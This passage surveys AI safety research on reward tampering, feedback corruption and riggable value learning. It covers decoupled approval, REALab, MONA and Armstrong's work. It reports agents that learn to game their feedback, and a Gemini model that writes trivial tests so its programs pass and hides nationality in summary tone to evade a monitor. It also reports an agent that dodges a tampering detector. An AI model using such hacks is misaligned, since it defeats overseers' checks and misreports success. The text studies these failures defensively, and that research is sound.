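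The earlier choice therefore also applies to the predictive model. A TI-considering agent may try to preserve its model, or ensure that any change to it comes with a matching change to the reward function, while a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Both conclusions assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

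If the agent leaves its model alone, the relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs stays stable, which makes the beliefs interpretable "at least in principle", as Everitt and colleagues put it. In practice the reward function may still interpret them incorrectly, and the agent could then earn reward by reaching a belief state that the function wrongly scores as success. The beliefs also have to contain the relevant facts. A belief state can hold no more information than the history it summarises, so if no observation ever reveals whether the agent has done the task, its beliefs won't either. The fake-diamond grid meets this condition, because the agent starts with a clear view and can always clear it again by adding a fifth fake. The diamond's real position is therefore useful to a model trained to predict future observations.

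A TI-ignoring agent that uses its current reward function and bases its rewards on beliefs combines both remedies, so under the assumptions above, neither kind of tampering is an instrumental goal for it. Everitt and colleagues prefer this approach to locking or encrypting the reward process because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. Reward gaming is still possible if the reward function rewards the wrong outcome.

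## Corrupting the feedback an agent learns from

A good reward function is often too hard to write by hand, so designers train one on people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. An agent that can influence those judgements, or the numbers that record them, can change what earns reward without editing the program or deceiving a sensor. Researchers call this feedback tampering, but they disagree about what kind of failure it is.

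Everitt and colleagues' reward tampering paper treats corrupting feedback as a form of reward-function tampering, because feedback determines what the implemented function will become and interfering with it changes the function indirectly. They count the rocks-and-diamonds agent that avoids its user as an example. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that learn a reward function while maximising it, which makes the person's feedback a target for optimisation. It describes riggable learning, whose expected result depends on the agent's policy, as "akin to" having an incentive for feedback tampering. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treats feedback as data. The user has a true answer to give, but the agent's actions may corrupt it before it reaches the learning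 algorithm.

These classifications suggest different remedies. If feedback tampering changes the reward function, the natural response is to judge plans by the current function, whereas if it corrupts data, it is to use a learning rule that gives the right result despite the corruption.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, argue that changing the function that produces feedback is equivalent to corrupting its output at every step, provided the agent observes the same numbers. By this reasoning, the corrupted-data model also covers a user whose preferences have permanently changed. The argument is sound for training, because a learning algorithm can respond only to the numbers it receives. But using the model also requires a true answer to compare those numbers with. For a personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues take this answer from the user's idealised preferences "prior to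 any manipulation". A designer who adopts the model has therefore decided that the user's earlier preferences are the ones that count. Identifying rigging requires no such decision, because it only involves comparing what the process would learn under different policies.

### When any reward might be false

An earlier version of the corrupted-data model dealt only with rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add a corruption function $C$ to an ordinary MDP. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which corresponds to the intended reward, and the agent observes

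$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In one hypothetical example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that $C_s$ returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The cause of the error makes no difference in this model, so it covers reward gaming as well as tampering. Another example is a real agent, trained on a boat racing game, that circled in a lagoon and repeatedly hit the same targets for points while losing every race.

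They measure an agent by its regret, which is the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. If the true reward function and the corruption function could be anything at all, no agent does well. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi, s_0, t),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of possible environments, $s_0$ the starting state and $t$ the number of steps. In words, the worst-case regret of the cleverest policy is at least half that of the most foolish one.

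The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Replace the true reward $\dot R(s)$ with $1 - \dot R(s)$, and change the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay exactly as they were. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to $t$. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original environment. The highest total in the mirror image is then $t - m$. The agent's regrets in the two environments sum to

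$$M + (t - m) - t = M - m,$$

so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more, while the worst possible policy has a regret of $M - m$. For the robot, this means that avoiding the shower is no safer than standing in it. If it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

This result is unsurprising, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because nothing connects observed rewards to true ones when every kind of corruption is possible. Their next result is more troubling because it holds even when only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and states with high true reward are plentiful. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. In some environments, both lose almost as much as possible, an average of $1 - 1/n$ per step when $n$ states are at risk of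 corruption. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The second agent fails even though it pursues true reward, because it cannot distinguish a state with a falsely high reward from one with a truly high reward.

The agent can't check a reward because it observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. So if a state is "self-aggrandising", meaning that its observed reward is much higher than its true reward, the agent gets no observations from other states that contradict the observed reward.

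### Judging a state from somewhere else

The 2017 paper's remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another state. Several existing methods have this feature. An agent that watches a human expert learns something about the states the expert is heading for, and one that learns human values from stories learns about situations it has never been in.

A case with two states shows how much this helps. Suppose the agent knows at most one state is corrupt, and from either state it observes a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. Both states would have to be corrupt for either observed reward to be wrong, so both rewards must be right. An ordinary agent would observe the 0 only from the first state and the 1 only from the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

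More generally, suppose that at most $q$ states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, at most $q$ observations are wrong and all the correct ones agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

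The vote works only if the corruption depends on the state from which the agent observes. This is plausible for a faulty sensor but much less so for a person, because a user whom the agent has misled stays misled wherever the agent goes next, and gives the same false judgement in every state. The 2017 paper recommends different assumptions for irrational supervisors and systematic misjudgements. For these cases it offers a partial remedy, quantilisation, which uses randomness to limit how hard the agent optimises and can help if states with high reward far outnumber corrupt ones.

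### Learning from approval

Kumar and colleagues extend the model from rewards to feedback of any kind. A corrupt feedback MDP consists of an ordinary MDP, a set of queries, a set of possible feedback and a corruption function $c$. At each step the agent takes an action $A_t$ and also submits a query $K_t$. The user's true feedback is

$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t),$$

but the agent receives

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

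The corruption depends on the next state, $S_{t+1}$, so the agent's action can affect the feedback before the agent receives it. The agent's designer chooses the feedback function $\delta$, which can return rewards, demonstrations or advice. The true reward function of the MDP serves only to evaluate the agent.

Uesato and colleagues use approval as feedback. The query is an action, and $\delta(s, k)$ expresses how much the user approves of action $k$ in state $s$, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent can therefore pick the action with the highest approval at each step and ignore later feedback, which is called myopic optimisation. The method assumes that the user understands the environment well enough to judge where an action will lead.

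Approval alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose that every state $s$ has a fixed offset $c_s$ that it adds to any feedback the agent receives there:

$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s.$$

For example, the agent may be able to press a button that raises its feedback score. An ordinary approval agent requests feedback on the action it is taking, so the feedback for action $a$ is $\delta(s, a) + c_{s'}$, where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. If the button adds enough, pressing it scores higher than every action the user actually approves of.

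### Why decoupling cancels a constant offset

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy in each state. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the user for feedback on the other, $k$. Training then updates the policy using that feedback.

Uesato and colleagues apply this to policy gradients, a family of training methods that make an action more likely in proportion to the feedback it receives. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$. The size and direction of each update are proportional to

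$$\big(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

The last factor is the score function, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make $k$ more likely. The expected update has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The first part is what the agent would learn from honest feedback. In the second, the offset $c_{s'}$ depends on the next state, which depends on the action $a$ and not on the query $k$. Since the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations:

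$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The expected score function is zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The second part is therefore zero no matter how large the offset is. On average, the agent learns what it would have learned if nobody could tamper with the feedback.

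An example from the paper's appendix has two actions. The user gives the desired action an approval of 1 and the corrupting action an approval of 0, but taking the corrupting action adds 10 to the feedback. Suppose that the policy currently chooses each action half the time, and that raising its single parameter $\theta$ makes the corrupting action more likely. The score function is then +0.5 for a query about the corrupting action and −0.5 for a query about the desired one. The four equally likely cases are:

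| Action taken | Action queried | Feedback | Push on $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting | Corrupting | 10 | +5 |
| Corrupting | Desired | 11 | −5.5 |
| Desired | Corrupting | 0 | 0 |
| Desired | Desired | 1 | −0.5 |

The average push is −0.25, away from the corrupting action, and honest feedback would give the same average. An agent that always asks about the action it takes encounters only the cases in the table's top and bottom rows. Its average push is +2.25, so it learns to tamper. Decoupling does make learning noisier, because the large pushes cancel only on average.

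This defence doesn't require the user to recognise tampering. In the example, the user gives the corrupting action less approval because it is less useful. Many other defences depend on somebody noticing the tampering, so they fail once the agent finds a way to tamper that nobody notices.

### A correlation that brings tampering back

Uesato and colleagues also built a decoupled version of Q-learning, but choosing the action and the query independently within each step was not enough. Their first version learned to prefer the corrupting action in the same two-action example. The program's estimates determine both which action it takes and which action it requests feedback on. While the estimates favour the corrupting action, the program often takes it and often requests feedback on it, so most of the inflated feedback is about that action. Queries and corruption therefore become correlated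 over training, although neither causes the other.

The fix is to make each update larger when the query was unlikely, which offsets the difference in how often the program queries each action. In 98 of 100 runs from random starting estimates, the corrected version favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps. Without the correction this happened in 15 runs, and without decoupling in none.

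A causal diagram of a single step has no path from the query to the corruption in either version, so it would not show that one of them learns to tamper. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyse the learning algorithm instead of assuming that it maximises a known utility. They proved that the corrected version of Q-learning converges to a policy that maximises true approval, provided the program keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. The derivation above for policy gradients concerns the expected update, and there is no general proof that training a neural network this way ends at the best policy.

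### Actions that inflate their own approval

The cancellation requires the offset to be the same for every query. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the observed feedback specifically for queries about themselves. The offset then depends on $k$ as well as the next state, so the expectation no longer splits into two factors.

The two-action example shows this effect if we change it so that the corrupting action adds 10 to the feedback only when the query is about that action. The feedback in the second row of the table then falls from 11 to 1, and the push changes from −5.5 to −0.5. The average push becomes +1, so the decoupled agent learns to tamper.

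How likely the agent is to take the corrupting action makes a difference, however. If the policy chooses it with probability $p$, the expected push is

$$p(1-p)(10p - 1),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below one-tenth. The agent has to take the corrupting action and ask about it in the same step to benefit, and for a rare action that coincidence is very rare. Without decoupling, the expected push is $9p(1-p)$, which favours tampering at every probability. The calculation supports a suggestion by Uesato and colleagues, who did not prove it in general, that decoupling might still work if self-aggrandising actions are unlikely enough at each step. This would protect an agent that starts out honest, but not one that already tampers often.

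They consider the assumption of a constant offset too strong for many real settings, and persuasion is one example. An assistant that convinces its user that a one-page summary is as good as a thorough search raises approval of summaries and may lower approval of searches, rather than raising approval of everything by the same amount. Decoupled approval removes a bias that affects all answers equally, but a manipulative assistant has most to gain from changing how the user ranks the answers.

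### Storing the reward in movable blocks

To test these ideas, the same DeepMind group built REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. An ordinary simulator passes the reward to the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, all feedback passes through registers, which are physical objects inside that world.

The main type of register represents a number as the distance between two blocks along one axis. To write a number, the system places the second block at that distance from the first block's original position. To read it, the system measures the current distance between the two. If the agent pushes the second block, it corrupts the feedback only until the system writes the next number, but if it moves the first block, it corrupts all later feedback as well. Kumar and colleagues chose this design so that moving the blocks could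 represent both a user's momentary misreport and a lasting change in the user's preferences.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and taking it ends the episode. The best strategy is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number in the register ever differed from the number written there by more than 10. These were their results in 2020:

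| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row received its true reward directly, so it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Its 6% is probably the rate at which an agent in this world disturbs them by accident. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients tampered no more often than this agent did.

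Most of the improvement came before decoupling, though. With policy gradients, replacing reward with approval and a short horizon reduced tampering from 78% to 18%, and decoupling then reduced it to 6%. The approval agent without decoupling collected apples as intended until its route took it close to a register, then threw the register to raise its feedback and went back to the apples. It never made a detour to reach a register, because a myopic agent doesn't count the benefit of tampering later.

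Using a detector to punish tampering can go wrong. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent it had not encountered before. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the detector's output, and ended the episode when the detector was more than 50% confident that the agent had tampered. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each of them a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

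Each result averages only two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes for each measurement. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20 points. The drop from 18% to 6% is therefore probably real, but the difference in return between 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to mean much. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the policy gradient agents tampered in 1% of episodes with or without decoupling. The approval in that task came from a program trained to avoid tampering, which may have been enough to keep tampering low without decoupling.

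The approval in these experiments came from a neural network, not a human. The network was taken from the agent with secure reward, so it had already learned the task, and it scored each action by how much better it was than the average action. A human approver would have to imagine the consequences of actions that the agent submits for approval but never takes, and would tire long before the end of training, which took roughly 100 million steps.

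The blocks also suit decoupled approval better than a person would. Kumar and colleagues point out that moving them can shift the feedback permanently by a constant amount or change it at the current step, but can't permanently raise it for particular actions. An agent could also do its task without ever noticing the registers, and in some experiments the researchers had to place them closer to the apples before the agent found out that it could tamper. An agent would find it much harder to avoid influencing a person who both sets the task and judges the result. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard REALab as an incomplete test. A method that passes may still fail elsewhere, though failing REALab should worry its designers.

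### Looking one step ahead

Short horizons did most of the work in the Unlock Door task, and a later method relies on them without decoupling. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which gives the method its name. Instead of maximising total reward, a MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

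where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer in advance.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy needs at least two steps and neither is sufficient alone. Typically, one step weakens the evaluation and another exploits the weakness. They use the path criterion for instrumental control incentives to show why a short horizon helps. Later states and rewards are not part of the MONA agent's objective and do not affect any part of it, so the agent has no incentive to control them. The overseer does not need to detect the hack, because the agent gets no credit for the hack's later reward.

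The MONA paper tested this in three environments. In the two that use a language model, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards for each step and differed only in their horizon.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. Another copy of the model checks whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all expect the same output, and then to write programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held over ten training runs for each method. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer", which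 may have affected what it explored.

In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's finances in 70% of cases and their nationality in all of them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical figures. Average monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

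The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the ordinary agent still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, a case of input tampering. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise it performed well without tampering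 at some horizons. The approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved correctly, so the experiment doesn't test an overseer who lacks a solution.

Farquhar and colleagues also report a failed experiment with two agents in an auction. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. Under ordinary training, the agents explored collusion but never settled on it, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents it.

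### Where the overseer's foresight comes from

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction in the loan task with a trial run. A frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, made the loan decision from the summary, and the result served as the summary's approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. Although the agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, it could still influence another model that was easily swayed.

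Delegating the prediction carries a similar risk. An overseer might use a prediction market to forecast how well a summary will turn out. Traders who notice the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would unknowingly approve of the trick.

Keeping outcomes out of the approval limits what the agent can achieve. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because its overseer would not approve of it. It can still do somewhat better than its teacher. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval measures how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. They intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and don't recommend it for the systems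 of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and correct.

### What a single step can still do

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming environment, the model could skip the trivial tests and write a program that looks up the expected answer for each test. A chatbot also needs only one reply to tell users what they want to hear. The same limitation follows from the path criterion, because the path from the current action to the current approval remains, and the agent may have an incentive to mislead whoever provides that approval.

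An agent with a short horizon can still carry out a hack that extends beyond that horizon. The first step may happen to earn high approval for other reasons, and the agent can then exploit the resulting situation. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. A user's preferences may also drift as a side effect of actions that the user approved one at a time.

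Much therefore depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent cannot do unacceptable harm within it. They expect this to severely constrain very capable systems. For an assistant that talks to its user, one persuasive message may be too large a step. Decoupled approval would help if the message made the user rate everything more generously, but not if it made the user prefer what the assistant can most easily deliver.

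## Steering the process that learns the goal

An assistant that changes what its user prefers also changes the goal it is supposed to be learning. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) described agents that manipulate the process that selects their values. Armstrong and colleagues (2020) study this problem in agents that learn a reward function while acting on it, and give definitions that separate manipulation from ordinary learning.

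The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child adopts whichever reward function the answer indicates and never asks again. Reward is easier to get from banking, so the banker function $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function $R_D$ gives 1. The child knows this and tries to maximize its reward under whichever function it finally adopts. If it can also guess what each parent will answer, it may be able to choose its career by deciding which parent to ask.

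### Three kinds of learning process

Suppose the agent takes $n$ actions and receives an observation after each one. The complete record of actions and observations is the history $h_n$, and a reward function assigns a number to every complete history. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process $\rho$ as a probability distribution over reward functions for each complete history:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

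For the child, the probability of $R_B$ is 1 after any history in which a parent answered "banker" and 0 after any in which a parent answered "doctor". The definition is deliberately broad and covers every procedure that ends in a conclusion about the goal, including ones that nobody would want to call learning.

The agent does not know which environment $\mu$ it is in, but it has a prior $\xi$ that gives each possible environment a probability. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of the environment alone, and the process follows from that rule:

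$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The history appears on the right-hand side only as evidence about the environment. The agent can choose which evidence to collect, but its choice does not change the underlying fact.

The second property, being unriggable, is weaker. After a complete history, one can average the candidate reward functions, weighting each by its probability:

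$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R.$$

The process is unriggable if, from every point $h_m$ in the history, the expected value of this average,

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n),$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent's view of its goal may still change a great deal, but no policy shifts it in a direction the agent could have predicted. If some policy does, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because beliefs about a fixed fact, averaged over all the evidence that might turn up, equal the beliefs the agent started with.

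The child's rule for interpreting answers can fall into any of these categories, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

Suppose the child is sure that its parents agree, and thinks they are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The process is then uninfluenceable, because their answer is already fixed and the child will learn it whichever parent it asks.

Now suppose that the four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent says "banker" half the time, so asking either one leads to the same expected reward function, $(R_B + R_D)/2$. The process is therefore unriggable, but it is still influenceable. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother is certain that $R_B$ is correct and might be in this world, so the rule $\eta$ would have to assign $R_B$ probability 1 in this world.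 A child who hears "doctor" from the father might also be in this world, so $\eta$ would have to assign $R_D$ probability 1 as well, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to 1.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is now riggable, because asking the mother always leads to $R_B$ and asking the father always leads to $R_D$. The child can therefore choose its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask, and a child who wants reward asks the mother.

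A small change in what an agent can do may make a learning process riggable. Armstrong's post *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting authorised users to the private part of a forum, and recognises them by whether they know a password. If the bot can send only a fixed request for the password, it learns whether each user already knows it. If it can send any message, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and then let them in. Armstrong concludes that rigging is a form of wireheading to which agents that learn values are especially vulnerable. A reader replied that knowing the password is a poor measure of being authorised, which would make the bot's behaviour reward gaming. Both descriptions fit, because the measure was adequate until the bot could change what users know.

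### Unriggable processes can still go wrong

An agent can gain by manipulating a learning process even if the process is unriggable, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half with or without the swap. The agent still makes the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. Unriggability rules out a predictable shift towards rewarding white or black victories, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing whether its reward function matches the side it plays.

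Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless proved that the two properties are nearly equivalent. For every unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one, usually over a larger set of environments. The new process gives every observation the same probability as the original and has the same expected reward function after every complete history. These quantities determine each policy's expected reward, so the same policies are optimal under both processes.

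For the child whose parents answer independently, the construction assigns a reward function to each of the four worlds:

| Mother's answer | Father's answer | Assigned reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | $1.5\,R_B - 0.5\,R_D$ |
| Banker | Doctor | $0.5\,R_B + 0.5\,R_D$ |
| Doctor | Banker | $0.5\,R_B + 0.5\,R_D$ |
| Doctor | Doctor | $1.5\,R_D - 0.5\,R_B$ |

If the mother says "banker", the first two rows remain and are equally likely. Their average is $R_B$, as in the original process. The same check works for the other three histories.

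The theorem doesn't rule out the chess player's swap, because an agent with the matching uninfluenceable process would choose the same policy and make the swap too. An uninfluenceable process guarantees that the agent learns about something outside its control, but that something may have little to do with what the designers wanted. The negative weights in the table are a sign of this, since neither parent ever suggested that success as a doctor should count against the child. The theorem also means that two processes with different causal diagrams can lead to identical behaviour.

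A later post by Armstrong, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, gives a more intuitive version of the construction. In it, a ghost has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. The child hears "banker" and "doctor" with the same probabilities as before, but either parent's answer now depends on a single fact, the ghost's opinion.

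The two versions differ once the child gets more information. Suppose it reads the mother's diary and concludes that she is 80% likely to say "banker", while the father's chance is still 50%. The child can now push towards banking by asking her, so the process has become riggable. The ghost's diary would change what the child expects to hear from both parents equally, so it would not create this opportunity. A process that is unriggable but influenceable depends on probabilities that happen to match, and new information usually makes them differ. Strictly, the definition requires the match to hold at every point in the history, so a child who might come across the mother's diary never had an unriggable process.

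### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse by every goal it might have. Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if, under every reward function the process could select, every possible outcome of the first policy scores lower than every possible outcome of the second.

Take the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. The penalty applies under both reward functions:

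| | Score under $R_B$ | Score under $R_D$ | Function the child adopts | Reward the child collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point more than asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child asks the mother anyway, because it compares 9 points as a banker with 1 point as a doctor. It gives up a point under either goal to end up with the one that is easier to satisfy.

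An agent that maximises the value of an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy if another is certain to do better under every candidate reward function. In the proof, the expected reward function is an average of the candidates that does not depend on the policy. A policy that is certain to do better under every candidate also does better under that average, so the agent prefers it.

For riggable processes, a theorem gives a result in the other direction: a process is riggable if and only if one can relabel its reward functions so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves weighted averages. Subtracting the penalty for asking the mother is an example. Without the penalty, the child's process is still riggable, but asking the mother loses it no reward under either function. The theorem therefore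 implies that the structure of a riggable process never prevents the agent from sacrificing reward, but not that every riggable agent does so. Whether it happens depends on which reward functions the designers choose.

### The career question in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents with Q-learning on a small grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point, the mother two squares east, the money is one square north, and a stethoscope is one square south. The money gives a reward of 10 under $R_B$, the stethoscope gives 1 under $R_D$, and every step gives −0.1 under both. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches. If it asks neither, it gives each reward function a probability of one half.

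They compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever it would have learned by walking straight to the mother. It doesn't have to make the walk if it already knows what she would say. The researchers took the mother's answer to be the correct one, so they could compare the reward each agent expected with the reward it really deserved. They ran the training 1,000 times for each setting. The table shows the values of the best policies:

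| What the agent believes about the answers | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
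| Parents agree, each answer equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but still walks over to hear it, because only a history that contains her answer makes $R_B$ certain. The detour takes four extra steps and reduces the total reward by 0.4 under both reward functions, so this is another case of certain loss. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

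The second setting is more worrying, because the agent avoids learning. It knows that either parent would say "doctor", and asking would then earn it at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it keeps its even split between the two reward functions, under which the money is worth 5. It therefore takes the money and expects 4.9 after the step penalty of 0.1. Since the correct reward function is $R_D$, its actual reward is −0.1.

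In the original example, the process was uninfluenceable when the parents agreed, but the agent in the grid can also ask nobody. Asking nobody is harmless in the table's last row, where the default even split is what the agent should believe before it asks. When the agent already knows that both parents would say "doctor", the even split contradicts that knowledge, and the agent can exploit the difference. Designers may well create this kind of gap by accident, since a neutral default looks safe.

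In the third setting, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, the agent pursues the wrong career and ends up with −0.3. Its average true reward is 2.45, less than half of what it expects. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0, only slightly more than the 4.9 it would average by taking the money without asking anyone. If she stood one square further away, it would stop asking because her answer would no longer be worth the walk.

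The third result depends heavily on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would have earned everything it expected. The parents' answers are independent and nothing in the environment makes either one right, so the designers have to choose whose answer counts. The grid shows how the definitions translate into behaviour, but the experiment assumes both the agents' knowledge of their parents and the correct answer.

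### Treating the goal as a hidden fact

To make a learning process uninfluenceable, designers have to tie the goal to something the agent can't change. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the options with a reward function written on a note in an envelope. If the agent has to maximise the function that was put in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that function is. If it has to maximise whatever function will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. A third version refers to the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from that about what the other note would have said.

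Everitt and colleagues call the first approach direct learning. Its best-known form comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. The parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants. It stays the same throughout the game, and only the human knows it. The robot has a reason to learn about $\theta$ because it cannot serve the human well without it, and the human has a reason to teach.

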